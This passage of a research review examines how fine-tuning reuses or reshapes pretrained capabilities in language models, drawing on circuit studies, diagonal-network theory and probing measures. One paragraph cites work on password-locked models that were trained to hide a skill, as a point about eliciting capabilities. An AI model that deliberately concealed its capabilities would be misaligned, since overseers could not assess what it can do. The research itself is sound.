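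Averaging scores over many prompts can also make a circuit appear to change. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes how averaging can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, and cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Wang and colleagues' adding and subtracting task mixes two operations and numbers of many sizes. Fine-tuning might make a model use a reliable heuristic more often and an unreliable one less. The edges in the averaged circuit would then change even if the edges used by each heuristic stayed the same.

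A better comparison would test what the circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit under every condition with only its own edges active, and keeping the edges that most of the repeated searches select. To study fine-tuning, a researcher could run the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model. If the circuit recovers most of the new performance, fine-tuning has reused it, even if the new list of edges looks very different. Prakash and colleagues ran this test on whole heads, but not on the edges between them. Wang and colleagues report no such test for Pythia, so their evidence of rewiring comes from comparing lists of edges.

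## Why strong features are cheaper to reuse

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning has not settled whether weak skills change more than strong ones. Theorists have studied the question in networks simple enough that they can calculate the result of fine-tuning from the pretrained weights. They can then vary the strength of one feature and calculate how the result changes.

Fine-tuning data rarely determine a single solution. A network with a million weights can fit a thousand examples in countless ways, and the one training reaches depends partly on the starting weights, which in fine-tuning are the pretrained weights. Researchers call this dependence implicit bias.

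### One path per feature

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyse a diagonal linear network. Its input is a list of numbers, the features, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The weight on each feature, called its coefficient, is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. The second layer is the readout. Each feature has its own path through the network, so features never mix. (There are really two paths per feature, one for positive and one for negative coefficients.)

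Lippl and Lindsey pretrain a network from weights close to zero until it fits a first task exactly. They then reset every readout weight to a constant γ, balance the positive and negative paths so that the output starts at zero, and train both layers until the network fits a second task exactly. Only the first-layer weights carry over from pretraining. A feature whose coefficient was p after pretraining keeps a first-layer weight of √|p|.

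Training changes a coefficient faster if its weights are already large. A training step changes the first-layer weight w in proportion to the readout weight v, and changes v in proportion to w. Their product therefore changes at a rate proportional to w² + v², which is |p| + γ² when fine-tuning begins. This quantity, c, is the feature's strength in the theory. The coefficient of a feature with c = 10 initially changes a thousand times as fast as that of a feature with c = 0.01, if the loss has the same gradient with respect to both coefficients.

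### The penalty on each feature

Lippl and Lindsey show that, of all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, training ends at the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature contributes

penalty = c × q(2b/c), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2)

Here b is the feature's coefficient after fine-tuning, and c = |p| + γ² is its pretrained strength plus a constant γ², which is small if the readout restarts near zero. The inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh, is nearly equal to its input for small inputs and grows like a logarithm for large ones. The result follows from a theorem in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) about how the initial size of each layer affects the solution that training reaches.

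The penalty is close to b²/c when c is much larger than b, and close to 2b × (ln(2b/c) − 1) when b is positive and c is much smaller than b. The table gives exact values for a feature that needs a coefficient of b = 1, with γ set to zero in the last column.

| Strength c | Penalty | Rise in penalty if b grows by 1% | Fall in penalty if c grows by 1% | First-layer weight after fine-tuning, relative to before |
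|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.001 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 7.1 |

An almost absent feature costs about 86 times as much as a strong one. The last column is the most relevant to the claim being tested because it shows the change in the inherited part of the network. Fine-tuning leaves the strong feature's first-layer weight almost unchanged and multiplies the weak feature's by seven.

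The penalty for relying on a weak feature grows only logarithmically as c shrinks, so reducing c by another factor of 100, to 0.0001, adds about 9 to the penalty. The network will still learn a missing feature if no other solution fits the data. Strength therefore matters most when the fine-tuning data are scarce enough that more than one solution fits. With enough varied examples, only one solution remains, and the penalty no longer affects which one the network learns.

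### Two features that fit equally well

The formula also applies when a neighbouring capability can substitute for the target. Suppose two features always have the same value in the fine-tuning data, and the data require only that their coefficients add up to 1. The slope of the penalty with respect to a coefficient b is 2 × arcsinh(b/c). The total penalty is lowest when the two slopes are equal, so b/c is the same for both features and their coefficients are proportional to their strengths.

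If the neighbouring feature has a strength of 10 and the target feature 0.01, the neighbour gets a coefficient of 0.999 and the target gets 0.001. The network then fails on new data in which the two features differ. This is the linear counterpart of the letter-counting shortcut. If the strengths are 0.5 and 0.3, the coefficients are 0.625 and 0.375, so a strong target feature reduces but does not eliminate reliance on the neighbour. Jain and colleagues' models with a strong target capability similarly drifted towards the shortcut.

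In the theory, a few contradicting examples are enough to force the target's coefficient to 1, whatever the penalty, because training continues until every example fits. Real fine-tuning usually stops earlier, so the stronger pretrained feature can keep more influence than the exact solution allows.

### Lazy, rich and nested regimes

The terms "lazy" and "rich" come from work on training from scratch. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing the overall size of the initial weights moves a network between the two regimes. With large weights, training is lazy, meaning the network's features stay nearly fixed and training mostly recombines them. With small weights, training is rich, meaning the features themselves change. In fine-tuning, pretraining sets a different starting size for each feature, so training can be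 lazy for strong features and rich for absent ones in the same network.

Strong features are in the lazy regime, where the penalty on a coefficient b is roughly b²/c, so splitting a coefficient across many features lowers the total penalty. When c = 10, replacing one coefficient of 1 with ten coefficients of 0.1 cuts the total penalty to a tenth. When c = 0.01, the same change only halves it, so the rich regime favours solutions with few features.

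Lippl and Lindsey found an intermediate regime, which they call nested feature selection, when a feature's pretrained coefficient is moderately smaller than the one it needs, as in the row for c = 0.1. The network still favours pretrained features over new ones, but it also favours using only a few of them. Dependence on pretrained strength and the preference for sparse solutions trade off exactly, so a network cannot maximise both. In every row of the table, the third column exceeds the fourth by one, and Lippl and Lindsey prove a general version of this as a conservation law.

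The lazy regime is the closest match to a wrapper because the inherited features stay intact and fine-tuning adds a small adjustment to the readout. But a wrapper is localized, whereas lazy fine-tuning spreads its adjustment over every strong feature that helps. Nested feature selection resembles amplification, since fine-tuning picks out a few existing features and strengthens them. The rich regime resembles a new circuit, because the first-layer weights grow severalfold and the penalty depends little on what pretraining left there. Rewiring has no counterpart because a network with a separate path for each feature has no connections between features to change.

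### Shrinking the weights of image models

The theory suggests multiplying all the weights by a number below 1 after pretraining, which lowers c without changing what the fine-tuning task requires. When γ is zero, multiplying by about 0.32 divides c by ten, which moves a feature from the second row of the table to the third.

Lippl and Lindsey first tried this in diagonal networks pretrained on a task with 40 relevant features and fine-tuned on a task that needed only some of them. The networks learned more efficiently when the second task used fewer features, but only if their weights were scaled down. Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, showed the same benefit without rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey saw the ReLU result before they derived the matching penalty, and they call it a postdiction.

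In the image experiments, they pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 98 of CIFAR-100's 100 categories and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Rescaling by a factor below 1 improved accuracy. A factor of 0.5 also helped in each of their tests with ResNet-18 and VGG11, another image classifier, after pretraining on the larger ImageNet dataset.

To see whether the gain came from nested selection, they estimated how many independent dimensions the model's activations occupied before and after fine-tuning, and how many of those dimensions were shared. After rescaling, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions, and nearly all the remaining ones came from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning without rescaling did not reduce the number.

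A vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's, behaved differently. Rescaling its weights in either direction made it worse, and it already showed the signs of nested selection at its normal weight size. If language models are similar, they would amplify a few inherited features by default, but none of these experiments tested a language model. Lippl and Lindsey say their theory cannot explain why the two architectures need different scales.

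### The same base function with a different outcome

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks that start pretraining from weights of any size. Two of its findings limit what strength can predict.

In a diagonal network, the relative size of the first layer and the readout at the start of pretraining affects how much of the pretrained function the first layer stores, and therefore what survives when the readout is replaced. It does not affect the function itself, so two base networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to fine-tuning, one reusing its features and the other learning from scratch.

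Pretrained strength hardly matters in the other regime, which appears when the weights are large at the start of pretraining or when the new readout weights are large. Under the original penalty, if γ² is 100, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 10 has c = 110 and an absent one has c = 100. The penalties for b = 1 are then about 0.0091 and 0.0100, so the advantage shrinks from 86-fold to 10%. With these larger weights, the trade-off between sparsity and dependence on pretraining is no longer exact and only sets a limit. A network can do badly on both, but it cannot have the maximum of both.

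A lazy network did best when the second task used the same features as the first, a rich network when the second task used entirely different features, and an intermediate one when it used a subset. Anguita and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data, which is a more natural way to define strength than the size of a coefficient. With little data, the balance between the layers made almost no difference, because the network had learned too weak a signal to reuse. With more data, the balance mattered more, especially when the second task required new features. When pretraining was imperfect, a smaller first layer could help even if the two tasks used identical features, because it left room to correct them.

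Their ResNet tests broadly agreed with the theory, as smaller early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. They also pretrained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic with remainders, using the divisors 33, 145 and 194, and fine-tuned it on nine divisors. The divisors that shared no prime factor with the original three were noticeably harder to learn. This would follow from the penalty if the model's features correspond to prime factors, which they did not check directly.

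### How the learning rate changes the regime

The penalty assumes infinitely small training steps, so it doesn't account for the learning rate, which affects the result in real training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. When the models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained at higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their activations had turned further away from the base model's.

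In the counting experiments, models trained at a low learning rate may not have finished training. Rofin and colleagues hold the training loss fixed, so unfinished training cannot explain why low rates did less damage to general skills in their experiments. Whether low rates also favour shortcuts at equal loss remains untested.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by what happens within a single training step. As the step gets longer, the loss falls by less and less per unit of length, while the change in the activations keeps growing in proportion to the length. Large steps therefore change the model more for the same improvement. A diagonal network with 100 features showed the same pattern. Large steps erased features that pretraining had used but the new task did not need, while small steps kept them and still fitted the new data. Rofin and colleagues therefore identify low learning rates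 with the lazy regime and high learning rates with the rich one.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model still follows rules that fine-tuning was meant to delete, and how well a linear probe can still read the underlying information. The behaviour curves for three learning rates line up when the number of steps is multiplied by the learning rate, and the probe curves line up when it is multiplied by the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour therefore takes ten times as many steps to change, and the representation takes a hundred times as many. This makes the internal drift by the time the behaviour has changed roughly proportional to the learning rate. A low rate can suppress a behaviour long before it removes the underlying information, which is the condition for a wrapper.

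Rofin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did more damage to general abilities when it started from later pretraining checkpoints, even though these are better models. This fits poorly with the idea that better-established skills are safer. The researchers trace the effect to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper region, where a step of a given size changes it more. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning shifted the activations by the same amount when it started from any checkpoint before developers cut the pretraining learning rate, and by much more when it started from later ones.

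The link between the rate cut and sharpness is a correlation, and Rofin and colleagues tested mostly models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The damage falls on skills that the fine-tuning data don't exercise, so a strong target capability could still survive. But a strong neighbouring capability may be easier to damage in a heavily pretrained model than in a lightly pretrained one, even though the heavily pretrained model is more accurate at it.

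### Learning a new feature beside the old ones

If the pretrained network lacks the target feature, the penalty for learning it is high, but learning it doesn't have to change the rest of the network much. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for a network with one hidden layer. The target function is a sum of m + 1 ReLU units. The pretrained network already matches m of them exactly and has one spare unit with tiny weights pointing in a random direction.

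The output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones. A hidden unit then changes direction at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the tiny spare unit turns quickly while the pretrained units barely move. With high probability, the spare unit ends up pointing in the missing direction. The number of examples needed grows with d, the number of inputs, and does not depend on m. Learning all the units from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

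The proof requires the units' directions to be at right angles and d to be large compared with m². If d is too small, the spare unit may start too close to a wrong solution and get stuck. An experiment relaxed the first condition, using 20 known units, one missing unit, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Training only the output weights could not supply the missing unit. Full fine-tuning with one learning rate fitted the training data but distorted the old units and did worse on new data. The two-speed method caused almost no distortion but needed many more passes through the data.

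The target feature's strength was zero under every method, but the training method determined whether fine-tuning added one unit or disturbed all of them. Fine-tuning can therefore make a small, localized change whether a capability is weak or strong, so the size of the change alone would be a poor sign of the capability's strength.

### Strength as a coefficient

The graded penalty depends on resetting the readout, which developers don't normally do when they fine-tune a language model. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) keep the readout, so fine-tuning starts from the pretrained function. They study the limit in which the two layers become equally large. In that limit, the penalty is |b| for a feature absent from the pretrained function. For a feature that pretraining already uses,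 the penalty is zero if its coefficient keeps its sign and 2|b| if the sign has to flip.

In this version, the size of the pretrained coefficient enters only as a smaller correction, so whether a feature was present matters much more than how strong it was. If this version is closer to practice, a strong feature with the wrong sign would also make fine-tuning harder than having no feature at all.

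In their result, irrelevant features also increase the number of examples needed to find the right solution. Without noise, this number is proportional to s + f + m × ln(d), where s is the number of relevant features, f is the number of irrelevant features inherited from pretraining, m is the number of features that fine-tuning must learn or correct, and d is the total number of possible features. With a million possible features, 100 of them relevant and 5 of those missing from the pretrained network, the sum is about 169, compared with about 1,480 for learning all 100 from scratch. If the pretrained network also uses 200 irrelevant features, the sum rises to about 369.

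The penalty treats an inherited feature the same way whether or not the new task needs it, so it does not distinguish a strong target feature from a strong neighbouring one. Only the data can remove irrelevant features, and if the data are noisy, some may remain in the final solution. In this theory, strength therefore predicts that fine-tuning will reuse a feature, but not whether it should.

A feature's coefficient depends on how large a part the feature plays in the pretraining task, which is different from accuracy. Lippl and Lindsey's networks all perform that task perfectly, but two features in the same network can have coefficients of 10 and 0.01. Pretraining frequency is also an imperfect measure of the coefficient, because a rare feature that the network has learned exactly can have as large a coefficient as a common one. A language model's skill also involves many layers and components,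 and no single weight in it corresponds to c.

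## Measuring strength before fine-tuning

In a diagonal network, a researcher can read a feature's strength directly from the weights. A language model has no equivalent number, so predicting the effect of fine-tuning requires an indirect measure of strength in the base model. Accuracy, pretraining frequency and extractability are three of the usual measures, and all three are available before fine-tuning begins.

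### Accuracy at the ceiling and the floor

Most of the circuit studies describe the base model by its accuracy, which requires only a set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is informative in the middle of its range, as seen in the task of finding a letter's sixth occurrence.

Accuracy stops distinguishing models near 100%, as it did for Jain and colleagues' two best models at counting b's. A model's margin of confidence can vary more, and in GPT-2 small it kept growing on indirect-object sentences that the model already completed correctly.

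Accuracy near zero can also hide large differences. Suppose a model has to get all four steps of a calculation right. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve 1 problem in 10,000, and one that gets each step right 30% of the time will solve 81. On a test of 500 problems, the first would probably solve none and the second about 4, although the second is three times as reliable at every step.

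A low score can also come from the prompt, as when the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed misleading hints in plain text but not in chat format. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill, gets it to respond well. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. It is therefore difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. In the paper's experiments, a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a skill that the researchers had trained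 a model to hide.

Trying several prompts and keeping the best score improves the estimate, but the result is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Accuracy also doesn't show how the model computes its answers, and two models with the same score can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with small transformers that learned two copying tasks. In one task, the model copies the first letter of a five-letter string, and in the other it copies the last. The prompt shows four solved examples, such as "kqzbn:k", and then a new string, "jaegm:", without naming the task. The model has to work out from the examples that the answer is j and not m.

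The transformers had two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. Bruijns and colleagues trained them on 20,000 sequences in one of two orders. In the balanced order, each task made up half of the sequences throughout. In the imbalanced order, 90% of the sequences were copy-last for the first 10 epochs. That share fell steadily to 50% by epoch 90 and stayed there for another 30 epochs.

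The researchers trained 100 models in each order, with different random seeds. (An appendix gives 30 seeds per condition instead.) All 100 imbalanced models passed 90% accuracy on both tasks with new sequences, but only 22 of the balanced models did. The other 78 balanced models memorized the training sequences and copied the first or last letter of new ones more or less at random. When the researchers drew fresh training sequences in every epoch, 19 of 20 imbalanced models learned both tasks and none of the 20 balanced models did.

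The researchers then kept only the models that had passed 90% on both tasks and taught each one to refuse one of the tasks. In 90% of the fine-tuning sequences, a refusal token replaced the right answer to that task. The other 10% were ordinary examples of the task the model should keep doing. Models from both groups learned to refuse. The imbalanced models kept doing the other task with almost no disruption, while the balanced models began refusing it too and recovered only later in fine-tuning.

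The two groups' accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict this, as the first row of the table shows. The second row gives the accuracy after the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average. The last two rows come from activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a sequence whose solved examples followed the other task's rule, which made it apply the wrong rule. They then restored one activation from the correct run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The attention keys help determine which positions a head attends to.

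| | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 99.6% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy without second-layer attention | 2.1% | 99.1% | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy recovered through the second layer's attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy recovered through the input to the second MLP layer | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

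In the balanced models, both tasks depend on the second layer's attention. Without it, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing randomly between the first and last letters. In the imbalanced models, only copy-first needs that attention, and copy-last runs mainly through the MLP layer. The separation is partial and differs between seeds. For example, recovery through the MLP layer for copy-first has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

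Patching the fine-tuned models showed that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most in the base model. Fine-tuning had repurposed the existing pathway rather than changing only the readout. When both tasks used the same pathway, training the model to refuse one also affected the other.

A different measurement on the base models would have predicted the problem. A linear probe on the later layers could identify which task a sequence called for in the imbalanced models, but did much worse in the balanced ones. The activations for the two tasks were also almost at right angles in the imbalanced models, but pointed in nearly the same direction in the balanced ones.

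The researchers repeated the experiment with other learning rates, batch sizes and network widths. Some balanced models then developed separate circuits too, and these refused the wrong task less often. Across all the two-layer models, the specialization of a model's components had a correlation of −0.70 with its peak rate of unwanted refusals. Circuit layout therefore seems to matter more than the training order that produced it. In four-layer models, however, the correlation was only −0.21, so the effect may be weaker in language models, which have dozens of layers. The 22 balanced models in the main comparison are also the exceptions among 100 and may not be typical of balanced training.

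The experiment bears on the claim because two capabilities are both very strong as measured by accuracy, yet the effect of fine-tuning still varies. From the high accuracy, the researchers could infer that refusal training would have an existing circuit to build on, but not whether that circuit also served another function.

### The probability of an answer

Accuracy measures only whether the answer was right. The probability that the model assigns to the answer is a finer measure, and one experiment has tested how well it predicts the side effects of further training. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". Some texts stated ordinary facts, some were scrambled words, and some made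 fantastical claims. One of the fantastical texts describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and associates joy with the colour vermilion.

The researchers trained a language model on one text at a time, by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. They then checked whether the keyword turned up where it didn't belong. After learning the hurricane text, the model suggested vermilion as a colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and score it as

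priming = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before training)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100.

The researchers compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its place in the text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which let the researchers compare the same word in different contexts, so the rarity of the word itself can't explain the result.

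This is consistent with the claim that a weak start leads to a wider change. It also resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that a strong target capability confined the effect of fine-tuning to the wording used in training. But priming is a change in behaviour, and Sun and colleagues did not examine the circuits behind it. A surprising keyword also leaves more error for training to correct, so the weights may have moved further for that reason alone. One of the study's two remedies, discarding the largest weight updates, fits this explanation. That remedy and the other, rewriting the text, each reduced priming by 50–95% while the model still learned the new information.

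Like accuracy, answer probability has the weakness of depending on the prompt. The choice of prompt is easy in Sun and colleagues' setup because the prompt is the text the model is about to learn. But a developer who fine-tunes on thousands of varied examples would have to decide which prompts to average over.

### Counting the pretraining data

Except in small models built for an experiment, measuring pretraining frequency requires searching the training data, which is possible only when the developer publishes it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues did this for factual relations, such as a country and its capital, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They searched for 10,000 terms in about 2 trillion tokens of the text used to train the open OLMo models. They counted a co-occurrence for each training sequence that contained both the subject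 (France) and the object (Paris).

They then measured how simply the model stores each relation. A language model turns "Miles Davis plays the" into "trumpet" through many layers of nonlinear computation. For some relations, though, a single matrix multiplication plus a constant is a good approximation of all those layers:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject in a middle layer, o is the representation from which the model produces its answer, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They tested this map by using it to edit the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

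The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The average score passed 0.9 once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations that reached this co-occurrence threshold early in pretraining already had a good linear map by then. In OLMo-7B, this was true even at the first checkpoint the researchers tested, after 41 billion tokens.

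Frequency therefore predicts how cleanly a base model stores a fact, with a usable threshold. The threshold depends on the model, and three models are too few to show how it changes with size. Merullo and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models, so their results do not show whether facts above the threshold change less in fine-tuning. The penalty in Lippl and Lindsey's theory gives a reason to expect that they do, if a clean linear map corresponds to a large coefficient.

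In the same study, the measures disagreed for some relations. OLMo-7B correctly names a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt includes solved examples, but the causality score for this relation is 44%, and the average star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times in the whole dataset. This capability is strong by accuracy but weak by the other two measures. The model must be using some method that the linear map does not capture. During pretraining, the relation between a food and its country of origin showed the opposite pattern, with a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of 42%. That gap closed with more training. In the final model, the two measures differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

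When a model's training data are secret, the quality of its linear maps can be used to estimate how often a term appeared in them. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this. Fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it came within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression that used only GPT-J's accuracy and answer probabilities. Single estimates can be far off. The regression estimated that the constellation Boötes appeared 974,550 times, but the true number was 2,817. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

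Counting works for facts because both halves of a fact are words. Tracking objects in boxes or refusing a request has no such pair of words to search for, and a skill may draw on text that looks nothing like the task.

A count also leaves out when the examples appeared. Bruijns and colleagues varied the timing in a second experiment, with four-layer transformers that learned an artificial language. Its sentences described people by features such as name, job and pet, and five rules linked some of the features. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder. Some pretraining sentences broke the rules. In the balanced condition, these made up 40% of the data throughout. In the imbalanced condition, their share rose from 5% to about 80%, on a schedule that also averaged 40%. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on sentences that followed the rules.

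The fine-tuned models almost never broke a rule when generating text freely, regardless of training order. When a prompt set up a rule and stopped just before the word it applied to, models from the balanced condition were clearly more likely to break the rule. The total amount of rule-breaking text in pretraining was the same across conditions, so its frequency could not have predicted this difference.

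A third group trained in the reverse order, with the rule-breaking share falling from 80% to 5%. At the end of pretraining, these models were less likely to break the rules than the models trained in the original imbalanced order. After fine-tuning, they were more likely to break them, and did about as badly as models that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. Predictions based on the base models' answer probabilities would therefore have ranked the two groups the wrong way round.

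### Description length

The third family of measures assesses the feature itself. A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as much as on the model, because a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead proposes measuring the effort needed to learn the feature, in bits.

The idea comes from data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a model's activations for 800 sentences, and only the sender knows which sentences have the feature. Sending 800 yes-or-no labels takes 800 bits. If the activations make the feature easy to recognize, both sides can train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the remaining ones. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.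 The sender transmits the labels in growing blocks, and both sides retrain the classifier after each block. The total is

code length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the classifier trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov call this an online code.

The table works through two invented features, A and B. For simplicity, the classifier gives every right label in a block the same probability.

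| Labels sent | Probability of the right label, feature A | Bits, feature A | Probability of the right label, feature B | Bits, feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 160 | | 476 |

If the classifier reaches 0.95 on both features after seeing all 800 labels, an ordinary probe would give them equal scores. But the code lengths differ by a factor of three because the classifier learned most of feature A from only 100 examples, and a shorter code means higher extractability.

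Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared real part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) with a control in which they gave every word a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. On the activations of ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, so accuracy suggests that the layer encodes the random tags better. The code lengths were 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking with eight of them, and code length gave the right one with all ten.

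### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues used code length to predict the outcome of fine-tuning, and later work on the subject often starts from their result. They wanted to explain a puzzle about BERT, an early language model from Google. After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence follows from another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet BERT's activations contained the information needed to answer correctly, since probes could recover who did what to whom from them with over 90% accuracy.

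In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two things determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The first is how extractable the right feature (the target) is compared with the misleading one (the spurious feature), measured as the spurious feature's code length divided by the target's. A higher ratio means the target is relatively easier to extract. The second is the evidence in the fine-tuning data, defined as the share of examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. Jain and colleagues' counting experiments follow the same design. The number of b's is the target, the number of a's plus one is the spurious feature, and the strings without the planted pattern are the evidence.

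The first test used a simple recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature, or shortcut, was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors even though only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, a feature whose code was about a thousand times longer, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. This network had no pretraining, so the result concerns how hard a feature is to learn from raw input.

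In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They built 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a superficial cue. In one, the verb had to agree with its subject, and the cue was that the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and has the cue. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the cue but breaks the rule, so it is evidence against relying on the cue. Each dataset started with 2,000 examples in which the cue and the rule always went together. The researchers then added examples with the cue that broke the rule, at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model solved the task almost perfectly.

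Models needed less evidence to learn the rule when it was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the amount of evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, the models learned it even if no example contradicted the cue.

The relative measure predicted the evidence needed much better than the target's code length alone, whose correlation with it ranged from −0.08 to 0.48. This suggests that the target capability's absolute strength is a fairly weak predictor of whether the model will take a shortcut, and that it matters more whether a stronger neighbouring capability also fits the data.

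Lovering and colleagues also found that BERT and T5 could learn every target when no competing cue was present, so the models failed to learn the harder features because an easier cue was available.

The study is a limited test of wrapping because the researchers observed which feature a fine-tuned model used, but did not check whether the old mechanism stayed intact beneath a small addition. They also note that they have not shown that extractability causes the model to use one feature over another. Raising a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for example by training on a related task first, would test this. Unlike Voita and Titov, they computed code length by training the whole model on the feature, so their measure partly reflects how much training the feature needs. This makes it similar to excess description length (EDL), which counts the bits a model absorbs during fine-tuning.

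This kind of forecast also requires naming the spurious feature in advance. Lovering and colleagues could do so because they planted the feature themselves, but with ordinary fine-tuning data, nobody knows which of the model's many neighbouring capabilities happen to fit it.

### Extractability in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same two factors apply to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing them positively if a target feature was present and negatively if it was absent. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

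When the training data did not separate the target feature from the spurious one, models earned more reward on new prompts if the target was relatively easier to extract. Harder targets also required more training examples that contradicted the spurious feature. To earn a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature, the model needed such examples in 1% of the training data for a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task, and 50% for a task based on counting spaces.

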